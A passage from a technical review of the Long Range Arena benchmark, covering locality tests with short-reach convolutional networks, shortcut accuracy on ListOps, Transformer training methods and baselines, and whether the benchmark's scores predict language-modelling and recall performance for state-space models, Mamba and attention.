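SPT cut S4's lead from 11.7 points to 1.4 on the photographs, which the models read pixel by pixel. On speech, it cut the lead from 9.2 points to 5.0 for models that read in both directions but barely changed it for models that read in one direction. The Transformers again attended only within blocks and their neighbours, using blocks of 4,000 samples for speech, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. A sound wave is also close to the continuous signal that S4's equations assume, so S4's built-in bias may suit speech better than anything the Transformers learned from the recordings.

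## How much of each task is local, 2025

Self-pretraining, smoothed attention and fading kernels all raise accuracy on the LRA, and all tend to make a model favour nearby positions. That would be odd if the tasks depended on distant ones. In January 2025, Miralles-González and colleagues at the Technical University of Madrid tested whether they do by training networks that could only combine positions close together.

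### Networks with a short reach

Each network is a stack of convolutional layers. In every layer, a kernel of K weights combines a position with the ⌊K/2⌋ positions on either side of it, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A nonlinear function and a linear layer then work on each position separately. After n layers, information has travelled at most

$$R = n\left\lfloor \tfrac{K}{2} \right\rfloor$$

positions in either direction. The networks had four layers on Text and Retrieval and six on the other tasks. With a kernel of 5 on Text, R is 4 × 2 = 8, so the final vector at each position depends on 17 bytes, or about three words. The network averages these vectors and classifies the average.

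| Kernel | Reach with 4 layers | Text | Retrieval | Reach with 6 layers | ListOps | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 12 | 45.24 | 46.63 | 51.80 |
| 7 | 12 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 18 | 49.26 | 49.05 | 51.42 |
| 11 | 20 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 30 | 50.59 | 64.47 | 51.56 |
| 21 | 40 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 60 | 52.28 | 70.25 | 52.01 |
| 31 | 60 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 90 | 52.93 | 79.84 | 51.20 |
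| 61 | 120 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 180 | 52.73 | 83.62 | 72.28 |
| Mega, as published | all | 90.43 | 91.25 | all | 63.14 | 90.44 | 96.01 |

On Text, a reach of 8 bytes gives 88.96% accuracy, 1.5 points below Mega and two points above the revised S4. A reach of 12 bytes matches Mega. The results on Retrieval are similar. These are the two tasks with documents of up to 4,000 bytes, and Tay and colleagues had described the required attention span as rather high on every task.

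Longer kernels lowered accuracy on Text, probably because of overfitting. Going from 5 to 61 weights per kernel raises the number of convolution weights in the network from about 0.7 million to 8 million, while the number of labelled reviews stays at 25,000. Reach and model size grow together in this experiment, so either could cause a change in accuracy.

Miralles-González and colleagues summarise the table by dividing each score by Mega's, and conclude that a reach of 30 tokens per layer generally gets fairly close to the best results. That ratio overstates how well the small networks do, because random guessing on Pathfinder would already score 52% of Mega's result. The share of Mega's lead over guessing that a small network recovers is more informative. That share is 96% on Text with a kernel of 5 and 92% on Image with a kernel of 61, but only 48% for the best small network on Pathfinder.

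The small networks also apparently used the improved training methods described below, since they trained on Pathfinder for 67 passes, the number the team used when it added easier images to the training set. Mega's published scores were obtained without those methods. This makes little difference on Text, where Mega reached 90.92% with them.

### Local features and a global average

A network of this kind computes

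$$g\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h(x_{i-R},\dots,x_{i+R})\right),$$

where h turns a short window of the input into a vector and g turns the average into scores for the labels. The whole review still affects the answer. If g is linear, every window casts a small vote for "positive" or "negative", and the average counts the votes. What the network cannot do is let one passage change the meaning of another. With windows of 17 bytes, it can treat "not very good" as a unit, but in "nothing about it is good" the first and last words never meet before the averaging.

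The Text result therefore shows that the task rarely needs an interaction between distant bytes. A model may still need to add up evidence from across the review, but nearly every architecture in this comparison can do that easily, so the task is a limited test of long-range dependence.

Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that forming words out of bytes is enough to classify most of the reviews. This agrees with the scores in the high 80s that Tay and colleagues report for models reading the same reviews word by word, compared with 89 to 91% for the small networks. The suggestion also fits the LRU's starting memory of nine tokens on Text and the very local kernels that S4 learned there through self-pretraining.

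### A few rows of the picture

Image accuracy rises with every increase in kernel size and is still rising at 61. With a kernel of 5, each final vector depends on 25 consecutive pixels, less than one row of 32, so the network cannot compare a pixel with the one above it. It still scores 46.63%, about four points more than the 2020 Transformer, which could attend to the entire image. With a kernel of 61, which scores 83.62%, the window covers 361 pixels, or about eleven rows. This is about a third of the image, so the result is local only in a loose sense.

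On Pathfinder, the networks stay near chance up to a kernel of 31 and then jump to 72.28%. Part of the reason may be that flattening the image puts vertical neighbours 32 positions apart. A kernel of 31 is too short to include both, so the network has to combine them over several layers, while a kernel of 61 includes both. The wider window must also matter, since a path can run the full height of the image. The network may be solving mainly the images whose marked path stays within a few rows.

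The small networks fall furthest short on Pathfinder. Each filter there combined only 4 of the 128 input channels, while on the other tasks it combined all of them. Miralles-González and colleagues don't explain this choice, which could have lowered the scores. They had no results for Path-X because they worked with a single graphics processor with 12 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

A model that uses only local steps can still solve Pathfinder if it takes enough of them, as the recurrent model of Linsley and colleagues does. The kernel test is stricter than requiring local layers because it limits the total distance information can travel.

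Results from a later architecture support this ranking of the tasks. *WaveSSM* (2026) describes a family of SSMs with a strong built-in preference for local patterns. These models outscored S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, but some versions did not scale to Pathfinder, and Path-X was infeasible for all of them. *WaveSSM* attributes these limits to a trade-off between favoring local patterns and capturing the very long dependencies in the hardest LRA tasks.

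### Guessing from the outermost operator

On ListOps, accuracy levels off at about 53%, ten points below Mega's, once the reach is 60 tokens. These scores should be judged against what a model can get by guessing well, which on ListOps is much more than the 10% expected from picking a digit at random.

The answers are unevenly distributed. If the outermost operator is a maximum, the answer is most often 9, because one 9 anywhere in the list settles the matter. For n random digits, the chance of this is

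$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

or 41% for five digits and 65% for ten. By the same reasoning, a minimum usually gives a low digit, most often 0, and medians cluster around 4. Only the sum modulo 10 gives all ten digits about equally often.

Miralles-González and colleagues worked out how much accuracy this gives. Always answering 0, or always answering 9, is right about 17% of the time. Choosing 9, 0 or 4 based on the outermost operator is right about 36% of the time. This second rule uses only the first token in the sequence and requires no arithmetic.

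The 2020 scores sit almost exactly at these two levels. Four of the eleven models scored between 15.8% and 18.0%, and the other seven between 33.7% and 37.3%. The seven higher-scoring models had probably learned to use the first token, and the other four probably had not. Tay and colleagues had instead taken the distance from random chance as a sign that the models were learning the task. The split would also explain the Performer's erratic results in 2021, when its runs seem to have divided between the two levels. *FLARE* (2025), which proposes an efficient form of attention, reports newer runs with the same pattern. Two kinds of attention scored about 17%, and four, including Performer, scored between 35.9% and 36.7%.

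A score of 63% requires more than the shortcut. Miralles-González and colleagues broke down the answers of one of their Transformers at that level by outermost operator. It did far better than the shortcut on maximum, minimum and median, where it had apparently learned when to reject the most common answer and to move its guess up or down. On sums modulo 10, it was still guessing at random. If the four operators are equally common in the outermost position, its accuracy on the other three must be about

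$$\frac{4 \times 63 - 10}{3} \approx 81\%.$$

The model failed on sums, the operator that tests what the task was supposed to test. Changing any argument of a sum changes the answer, so a model must evaluate every part of the expression. A maximum can be narrowed down from only a few tokens. In the expression `[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]`, the first two tokens already rule out every answer below 4. Local patterns of this sort may explain how a convolutional network with a reach of 12 tokens gets to 45%. Miralles-González and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far these patterns go toward explaining a score of 63%. Their breakdown also covers only one model, so other architectures with similar scores may fail on different expressions.

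*Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) applies a network designed to handle nesting to ListOps. The network splits the sequence into short chunks and merges neighbouring items within each chunk, in an order it learns, until one vector is left per chunk. It then repeats the process on the shorter sequence formed by these vectors. For a chunk size of k and a sequence of n tokens, it needs at most about k logₖ n successive merges, so it can train on inputs as long as those of the LRA.

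The best version of the recursive network reached at least 90% accuracy on ListOps expressions longer than those in its training data, while S4D and Mega did poorly on longer expressions. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that this is because a stack of linear recurrences has a fixed number of nonlinear steps, however deep the expression is. Yet SSMs scored slightly higher than the recursive network on the LRA, so a ranking by LRA score would not have shown the difference that ListOps was designed to reveal.

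### More varied data and a second objective

In the other half of the 2025 study, Miralles-González and colleagues tried to make up for the Transformer's lack of data and suitable biases through training, but without the separate pretraining phase that Amos and colleagues had used.

For Image, they altered the training photographs with a scheme based on AutoAugment, a published set of image transformations. For ListOps, they shuffled the arguments of each operator, because order doesn't affect the result of any of the four operators. In the expression above, the outermost operator has six arguments, the minimum has two and the median has five, so shuffling gives 6! × 2! × 5! = 172,800 versions of one training example, all with the answer 5.

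The Pathfinder models were trained on all three of the benchmark's difficulty levels and tested only on the hardest. This tripled the number of training images, so the number of passes over the data was cut from 200 to 67 to keep the number of training steps the same. When trained on the hardest level alone, without augmentation, the Transformer overfitted.

New examples are harder to make from text, so on Text and Retrieval the team trained the model to fill in hidden bytes and predict the label at the same time, minimising the sum of the two errors. They selected 30% of the bytes, replaced a third of these with random bytes and masked the rest. The selection changes on every pass, so the model never gets the same input twice. Filling in bytes also forces the model to use neighbouring letters, which helps it to form words.

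| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average | Average as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary | 62.90 | 90.33 | 90.80 | 88.15 | 96.28 | 85.69 | – |
| Mega | 61.15 | 90.92 | 91.32 | 87.60 | 94.78 | 85.15 | 86.25 |
| S4 | 56.00 | 91.01 | 90.73 | 89.59 | 93.61 | 84.19 | 84.03 |
| S5 | 62.75 | 90.21 | 88.96 | 85.53 | 95.60 | 84.61 | 85.21 |
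| gMLP | 62.45 | 89.94 | 90.37 | 89.89 | 97.26 | 85.98 | – |

With the same training methods, the five models score within two points of each other. The Transformer's average is 0.8 points above the 84.86% that Amos and colleagues got on these tasks with self-pretraining. The models' order in the table means little because different teams' scores for the same model often differ by a point or two.

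Mega and the SSMs gained almost nothing on average, although S4 rose by four points on Text and fell by almost as much on ListOps. Miralles-González and colleagues infer that these models had already reached their peak because their biases suit the tasks. The team ran Mega and the SSMs with the optimiser and schedule chosen for its other models, allowed Mega only softmax attention, and shortened S5's training on Retrieval for lack of time. More careful tuning might have put Mega or S5 slightly ahead again.

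### Kernels without built-in decay

The highest average belongs to gMLP, an architecture from 2021 with neither attention nor a recurrence. Each layer splits its channels into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

$$\hat Z = Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b),$$

where W mixes the positions. In the original gMLP, W was a free matrix with one weight for each pair of positions. Its designers noticed that, after training, the weights depended only on the distance between the positions, which makes the operation a convolution. Miralles-González and colleagues built it as a convolution from the start, with a separate trainable weight for every distance.

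This kernel is not constrained to decay or vary smoothly. The SGConv paper had attributed S4's success to decay and a small number of parameters. With enough variety in the training data, a model can evidently succeed without built-in decay. It is less clear whether it can also succeed with many more parameters, because the gMLP has only two different kernels per layer, or four on ListOps, and repeats them across 256 channels, whereas S4 has a kernel for every channel. This sharing keeps the number of weights low and may prevent some overfitting.

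### Learned, sinusoidal and rotary positions

The team then varied the Transformer's positional encoding, and also trained the rotary version without the new methods.

| Task | Learned, with methods | Sinusoidal, with methods | Rotary, with methods | Rotary, without methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 41.30 | 47.55 | 62.90 | 43.90 |
| Text | 64.49 | 88.47 | 90.33 | 69.73 |
| Retrieval | 83.31 | 87.06 | 90.80 | 85.34 |
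| Image | 67.87 | 85.52 | 88.15 | 58.84 |
| Pathfinder | 90.48 | 92.81 | 96.28 | 67.09 |
| Average | 69.49 | 80.28 | 85.69 | 64.98 |

Rotary embedding beats the sinusoidal encoding by 5.4 points, but more than half of that comes from ListOps. On the other tasks, the difference is two to four points. Learned encodings are much worse. On Text, the Transformer with learned encodings scored 64.49%, practically the same as in 2020, although it was also trained to fill in hidden bytes. Each position has its own independent vector, so the model has to learn which positions are adjacent from only 25,000 reviews. It scored 90.48% on Pathfinder, which has a quarter as many positions and about nineteen times as many training examples.

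Miralles-González and colleagues think rotary embedding works better than the sinusoidal encoding because it affects only the queries and keys, while an encoding added to the token vectors mixes with their content in later layers. On the Image, Text and Retrieval tasks, they left half of the rotary coordinates unrotated so that part of each query-key match depended on content alone.

Even with rotary embedding, the Transformer scored 20.7 points lower on average without the training methods, and 29 points lower on both Image and Pathfinder. The experiment did not test learned or sinusoidal encodings with ordinary training, so it does not show how much rotary embedding helps under the LRA's original conditions.

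### Six baselines for one architecture

The last column is itself a new baseline for softmax attention, and it disagrees with an older one. Amos and colleagues had also trained a rotary Transformer from scratch, and their scores on the same five tasks average 72.19%, or 7.2 points more. Here are the two results with four other Transformers trained from scratch:

| Source | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
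|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| *Luna* | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
| Coser and colleagues | 40.2 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 67 | 60.0 |
| Amos and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 41.20 | 69.29 | 76.45 | 52.55 | 74.31 | 62.76 |
| Miralles-González and colleagues, rotary | 43.90 | 69.73 | 85.34 | 58.84 | 67.09 | 64.98 |
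| Amos and colleagues, rotary | 47.90 | 79.08 | 82.31 | 75.04 | 76.64 | 72.19 |

The averages span 18 points and the Image scores span 33. All six models use full softmax attention, and none had any pretraining.

Size explains little of the difference between the two rotary models. On Image, where they are 16 points apart, the Madrid model had about two million weights in its layers. Amos and colleagues trained rotary Transformers of several sizes on this task and got 68.51% with 100,000 parameters, 71.50% with a million and 77.88% with ten million. Their smallest model scored almost ten points higher than the Madrid model, which was about twenty times as large.

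Tuning is the more likely cause. Amos and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes and checked that each baseline had stopped improving. Miralles-González and colleagues list the same settings for runs with and without their methods on each task, with no dropout. Augmentation can prevent overfitting without dropout, but the baseline had no augmentation, so leaving out dropout probably hurt it.

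The choice of baseline affects how much of the Transformers' improvement is credited to each change. Both teams raised the 2020 average by about 31 points. In Amos and colleagues' figures, better tuning, size and rotary embedding account for 18 of these points and pretraining for 13. In the Madrid team's figures, the same three factors account for 11 and the training methods for 21. A weak baseline makes later changes look more important. But even the strongest of the six baselines is 12 points below the revised S4, so choosing a stronger baseline does not close the gap under ordinary training.

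### Data efficiency and range

One objection is that these methods change the benchmark, which excluded data augmentation and pretraining. Training a model to fill in hidden bytes while it learns to predict the labels avoids a separate pretraining phase but uses the same kind of objective. On Pathfinder, the models trained on 480,000 labelled images instead of 160,000. The altered examples also give the models information about the tasks. Shuffling arguments teaches a model that their order is irrelevant in ListOps, and altered photographs teach it which changes to a picture leave the object the same. Under the original rules, a model had to learn this without altered examples.

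Miralles-González and colleagues reply that the LRA mixes up two abilities, learning from little data and relating distant positions, which a benchmark should measure separately. They recommend standard training methods for all models, so that a shortage of data no longer decides the ranking. Their own comparison is fair in this sense, because they gave Mega, S4, S5 and gMLP the same training advantages as the Transformer, and S4's average barely improved. S4 does lead under the original rules, but its lead seems to reflect data efficiency, which is still useful where labelled data are scarce and pretraining is impractical.

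The study's findings about locality limit what its Transformer scores show about range. If Text and Retrieval need only a few neighbouring bytes, matching Mega on them is no evidence that a Transformer can connect distant ones. Of the five tasks, only Pathfinder gives strong evidence of that ability. The Transformer scored 96.28% there, 24 points above the best small convolutional network and nearly three above S4. This supports the team's claim that SSMs have no special advantage in relating distant positions, but only for sequences of 1,024 pixels. For 16,384 pixels, the best evidence is still the 92.98% that Amos and colleagues reached on Path-X with a self-pretrained Transformer, four points below S4.

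Some researchers have since stopped using the average. *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a new sequence model, omits aggregate LRA results, citing the Madrid study among its reasons, and uses synthetic tasks instead. One task places two informative blocks far apart with irrelevant noise between them. Another requires the model to recall items across gaps up to four times as long as any in its training data.

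## Whether the scores predict performance elsewhere, 2023 to 2026

S4's 32-point lead over the Transformer on the LRA did not carry over to language modelling, even in the paper that introduced S4. Gu and colleagues took a strong Transformer language model, replaced its attention layers with S4, and trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The S4 model reached a perplexity of 20.95 with 249 million parameters, about 2% worse than the Transformer's 20.51 with 247 million. This was still a good result for a model without attention, since the best earlier one in their comparison had a perplexity of 23.3.

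S4 generated 48,000 tokens per second, about sixty times the Transformer's 800. It is faster because it updates a state of fixed size for each new token, whereas a Transformer attends to every earlier token. Somvanshi and colleagues caution that these figures come from batches large enough to fill the processor's memory, so they do not measure how long a single user would wait.

The lead carried over better to sampled signals. On a test of recognising ten spoken words from raw recordings of 16,000 samples each, S4 scored 98.32% and Performer 30.77%, while the ordinary Transformer needed too much computation to run on one graphics processor. With preprocessed features, which shorten each recording to 161 steps, S4 scored 93.96% and the Transformer 90.75%. S4 also beat Informer, a Transformer built for forecasting, and the other baselines in 40 of 50 forecasting settings. Half of the LRA's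 tasks use pictures read pixel by pixel, so the benchmark is closer to these signal tasks than a language-modelling test is.

### Recalling a pair from context

Predicting text often requires an exact item that appeared earlier, such as a name or a number. Here is a minimal version:

```
A 3 B 7 C 5 B
```

The next token should be 7, because 7 followed B the first time. At the last position, a time-invariant SSM layer computes

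$$y = K_0u(\mathrm{B}) + K_1u(5) + K_2u(\mathrm{C}) + K_3u(7) + K_4u(\mathrm{B}) + K_5u(3) + K_6u(\mathrm{A}),$$

where u turns a token into a vector and $K_j$ is the kernel's weight at distance j. If the last letter is A instead of B, the correct answer changes from 7 to 3. But the output changes only by $K_0(u(\mathrm{A})-u(\mathrm{B}))$, which is the same whatever digits the sequence contains. The layer therefore cannot select the right digit by itself. It passes on a fixed mixture of all the tokens, and the nonlinear functions after it have to unpack that mixture.

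Two attention layers can solve the task more directly. The first copies each letter into the vector of the digit after it, and the second attends from the final letter to the digit whose vector contains the same letter. This works at any distance because the attention weights depend on content.

Researchers call this task associative recall. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) traced most of the language-modelling gap between attention and gated convolutions to associative recall. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) studied the related task of copying a string, and proved that a model with a fixed-size state cannot copy strings of unlimited length, because the state holds a limited number of bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 16-bit numbers can hold at most about 1,025 arbitrary tokens. A Transformer avoids this limit by keeping a key and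 a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the text.

Recall depends on how a model uses its state as well as on how large the state is. *WaveSSM* points out that S4 adds every part of the input into the same state numbers, so separate passages overlap and are hard to recover individually. In the WaveSSM models, each state number represents a limited stretch of time. In one test, a model reads a 4,000-step signal in which markers pick out 2 to 20 short windows, and must later retrieve those windows and, for example, add them. The WaveSSM models had roughly a tenth of S4's error. Their state updates are linear, like S4's, so recall can improve without content-dependent weights, at least when markers show what to remember.

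### Selective models

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets each token influence the recurrence. For one input channel, it computes

$$x_k = e^{\Delta_kA}x_{k-1} + \Delta_kB_ku_k, \qquad y_k = C_kx_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ all depend on the current token. In S4 they are the same at every position. Suppose that A is −1. A token that produces $\Delta_k = 0.01$ leaves 99% of the old state in place and adds little of its own, while one that produces $\Delta_k = 3$ erases 95% of the old state. The model can thus skip filler words and store important ones.

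The influence of an earlier token s on the output at k also contains the product of $C_k$ and $B_s$, which resembles the match between a query and a key in attention. Mamba can therefore use the final letter in the example to pick out a digit. But it has to fit all the pairs into one state, and must select what to keep before it processes the letter that determines which pair is needed.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, argue that selection does not remove a preference for recent tokens. They prove that if every entry of the state fades at each step, the influence of a token falls at least exponentially with distance:

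$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial u_s}\right| = O\!\left(e^{-\kappa(t-s)}\right).$$

The rate κ depends on the slowest-fading entry. The theorem alone sets no practical limit, because an entry that keeps 99.99% of its value per step satisfies it and still lasts for about 10,000 tokens. Measurements in Mamba models of several sizes are more informative, because they showed influence falling exponentially with distance both before and during training.

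### Retrieval from long documents

To test whether this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues hid a statement in a long document and asked two language models to retrieve it. The statement contained a deliberate factual error, so the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, retrieved the statement about equally well wherever it was. Mamba-Codestral-7B, which accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, did well when the statement was near the end of the document but less well when it was near the beginning. Mamba-Codestral also specialises in computer code, so this comparison alone cannot show that the recurrence caused the difference.

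A second experiment was better controlled and used nearly the same task as the LRA's Image task. Wang and colleagues trained four models, including H3 (an SSM with gates) and RWKV (a recurrent architecture for language models), on CIFAR-10 photographs read as 1,024 pixels. They then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels.

| Model | Accuracy on intact images | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
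|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |

Mamba scored nine points more than the Transformer on intact images, but noise in about one row of pixels at the end lowered its score to close to the 10% expected from guessing. A higher score on a long sequence of pixels therefore does not imply that a model uses the sequence more evenly. Taking each model's answer from an extra token at the very end probably exaggerated the effect. S4 on the LRA instead averaged the vectors from all positions.

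The third experiment used associative recall and changed only the recurrence. A two-layer Mamba answered 98.4% of the questions correctly with 64 pairs to remember, but only 36.0% with 256 pairs. Fixing one entry of its transition matrix at 1, so that this part of the state never faded, raised accuracy with 256 pairs to 56.4%. Wang and colleagues reached 81.6% by also fixing another entry at 0, so that this part held only the current token, and using four layers. Without the fixed entries, four layers did no better than two.

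Fading weights, which help on most LRA tasks, can hurt when a model has to recall many separate items. Perplexity may not reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues note that predicting the next word depends mostly on recent context, so a model can forget distant text with little effect on its perplexity. This may be one reason S4 came so close to the Transformer on WikiText-103.

Some language models combine attention with state-space or related recurrent layers. Jamba, one of the best-known hybrids, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. The attention layers can look up exact items in the input, while the Mamba layers save memory. According to Somvanshi and colleagues, Jamba-1.5 stores 9 gigabytes of keys and values for a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for a comparable Transformer. Google DeepMind's RecurrentGemma combines local attention with a gated linear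 recurrence (RG-LRU). The designers of these models would have little reason to keep attention if it handled long inputs as poorly as the first LRA scores suggested.

### All six tasks at 50 million parameters

New architectures still appear with LRA scores in 2026, though often as a side test. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference*, ran one of the more complete comparisons. Their model, ES-SSM, is designed so that users can shrink it after training to suit a smaller computer. It builds every kernel from the same 32 fixed curves,

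$$G(j) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{32} M_k\,\phi_k(j),$$

and learns only the matrices $M_k$ that combine them. The curves $\phi_k$ are chosen to approximate any mixture of fading exponentials, so the model needs no HiPPO matrix. At each position, a gate computed from the current token scales the contribution of each curve. During training, the model often uses only the first few curves, which prepares it for losing the others later.

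The comparison included a Transformer with rotary embeddings, Mamba-2, and STU. STU is an earlier model that uses the same fixed curves but lacks the gates and the shrinking. All four models had 50 to 54 million parameters, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Passes over the data | Transformer | Mamba-2 | STU | ES-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 6 | 48.70 | 49.60 | 60.10 | 61.70 |
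| Text | 5 | 76.38 | 85.05 | 89.25 | 92.77 |
| Retrieval | 4 | 70.84 | 81.31 | 89.68 | 91.49 |
| Image | 10 | 61.21 | 78.08 | 91.24 | 92.88 |
| Pathfinder | 4 | 84.12 | 81.03 | 94.28 | 94.44 |
| Path-X | 2 | fail | 74.02 | 88.01 | 93.08 |
| Six-task average | | 65.2 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 87.7 |

These models are far larger than those of 2020 and 2021, but their training was much shorter. S4 was trained for 200 epochs on the Image data, while ES-SSM scored four points higher after ten.

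The Transformer could probably have scored higher. For each task, Song and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for all four models, which treats them equally but may suit some better than others. The Transformer's 70.84% on Retrieval is at least eight points below the scores that three teams got in 2021 with much smaller Transformers. On Image, it is 14 points below the rotary Transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch. On Pathfinder, however, its 84.12% is higher than the score of any of the six earlier baselines trained from scratch. Its five-task average of 68.3% also falls within their range, so it is not an unusually weak baseline for this literature.

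More surprisingly, Mamba-2 averaged 11 points less than the revised S4, which had appeared four years earlier, even though selection was meant to improve on S4's handling of content. Short training may partly explain the gap, but fixed kernels learned the same tasks well in the same number of passes, which suggests that their inductive bias suits the LRA better than selection does.

Song and colleagues also compared ES-SSM with Transformers outside the LRA. They trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion bytes of text, to predict it one byte at a time. The Transformer scored 0.94 bits per byte and ES-SSM 0.96, where lower is better. The Transformer was also about five times as fast on inputs of 2,048 bytes. The 22-point lead on the LRA disappeared on text, as it had for S4.

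ES-SSM's training may explain its small deficit. In a smaller experiment, training the model so that it could later be shrunk raised its error at full size by 0.03 bits per byte. Without that training, ES-SSM might have matched attention, but it would still not have had a lead anything like that of state-space models on the LRA.

ES-SSM kept a clear lead on spoken words, scoring 97.40% against 91.92% for a Transformer of the same size. It also led by five points on average in simulated robot control, but about 70% of that lead came from one of the nine datasets, on which the Transformer's results varied widely between seeds.

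### An ordinary recurrent network in front

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence*, ran a smaller test with four tasks and no Transformer. Their model, SPARC, is a linear recurrence like the LRU, except that each token adjusts how fast the state fades and rotates. The baselines included the GRU, a nonlinear recurrent network from 2014. The table leaves out two other linear recurrences that scored between 59% and 63% on average.

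| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 45.3 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| SPARC | 39.4 | 83.2 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| LRU | 38.6 | 82.2 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| RG-LRU | 39.1 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 38.0 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 31.7 | 47.4 |

The GRU has the best average because it leads on ListOps and Text. Wang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that its nonlinear updates help it combine bytes and nested expressions. RG-LRU and Mamba-3, both developed for language models, come last.

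All the scores are low, so the order is hard to interpret and may mainly show which models learn fastest. Orvieto and colleagues had reported 60.2% on ListOps and 89.9% on Retrieval for the LRU, more than 20 points above its scores here. The models in the new test had only four layers of width 64 and trained for 5,000 steps on Retrieval. If the batch size was 32, as in the paper's other classification tasks, they made 1.1 passes over the data, the same as the undertrained Transformer of 2020. On ListOps, every model except the GRU scored within four points of the 36% that a model can get by using only the outermost operator.

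Such scores depend a lot on the set-up. In the same paper, Wang, Zhong and colleagues also trained the models on a near-duplicate of the Image task, greyscale CIFAR-10 outside the LRA, again for 20,000 steps. SPARC scored 63.1%, five points below its LRA score, and Mamba-3 scored 47.2%, more than 15 points above its own LRA score.

In this study, LRA scores and language-modelling results ranked one pair of models in the same order. SPARC averaged five points more than RG-LRU on the four tasks, and its perplexity was 2% lower after both had trained on about five billion tokens of web text. The study did not test the GRU, which came first on the LRA, on language modelling.

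### Attention on physical simulations

In a comparison in *FLARE++*, full attention does well on inputs as long as the LRA's. The paper's model passes information through a small set of intermediate vectors, which it adapts to each input, and is mainly meant to predict physical quantities such as air pressure. Its error was on average 25% lower than that of its predecessor, FLARE, across five simulation benchmarks, but its average accuracy on the LRA was only 3.5% higher.

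The table gives the error in per cent on the three simulation benchmarks where full attention was affordable.

| Benchmark | Input points | Full attention | FLARE | FLARE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | about 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Darcy | about 7,000 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Airfoil | about 11,000 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Full attention was the most accurate of these models on Darcy and nearly matched FLARE++ on Elasticity, although its LRA average in the same paper was only 57.51%. One likely reason is that a simulation provides a target value at every point instead of one label per sequence. The comparison includes no SSM, so it does not show whether attention or an SSM would do better on such data.

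That LRA average is almost 15 points below the score of the rotary Transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch, so a new model can outscore full attention in this comparison without outscoring a well-tuned Transformer.

### Whether to keep using the benchmark

The LRA no longer separates the top models well. S5 averaged 87.46% shortly before Mega averaged 88.21% in 2022, and ES-SSM averaged 87.7% in 2026. An average of 88% shows that a new architecture can learn the tasks, but scores vary too much between teams to show that it is better than its predecessors.

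The LRA is still practical for small research groups, which can use it to test a new recurrence when a language-modelling comparison is beyond their budget. It needs no pretraining, and the Madrid team ran five of its tasks on a single small graphics processor. Song and colleagues used a processor with 180 gigabytes of memory for their language models.

The tasks also remain useful for comparing versions of one model under the same training. When Song and colleagues cut ES-SSM from 32 curves to two, accuracy fell by less than 4 points on Image, but by 11 on Path-X and 15 on ListOps, a difference that an average would not have shown. Models can also still improve on ListOps, where the best score little more than 60%.

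Some new models still have no successful result on Path-X, for different reasons. The *WaveSSM* models were too computationally demanding to run on it. The Transformer in the ES-SSM study failed after two passes over the images, whereas the revised S4 had trained for 50.
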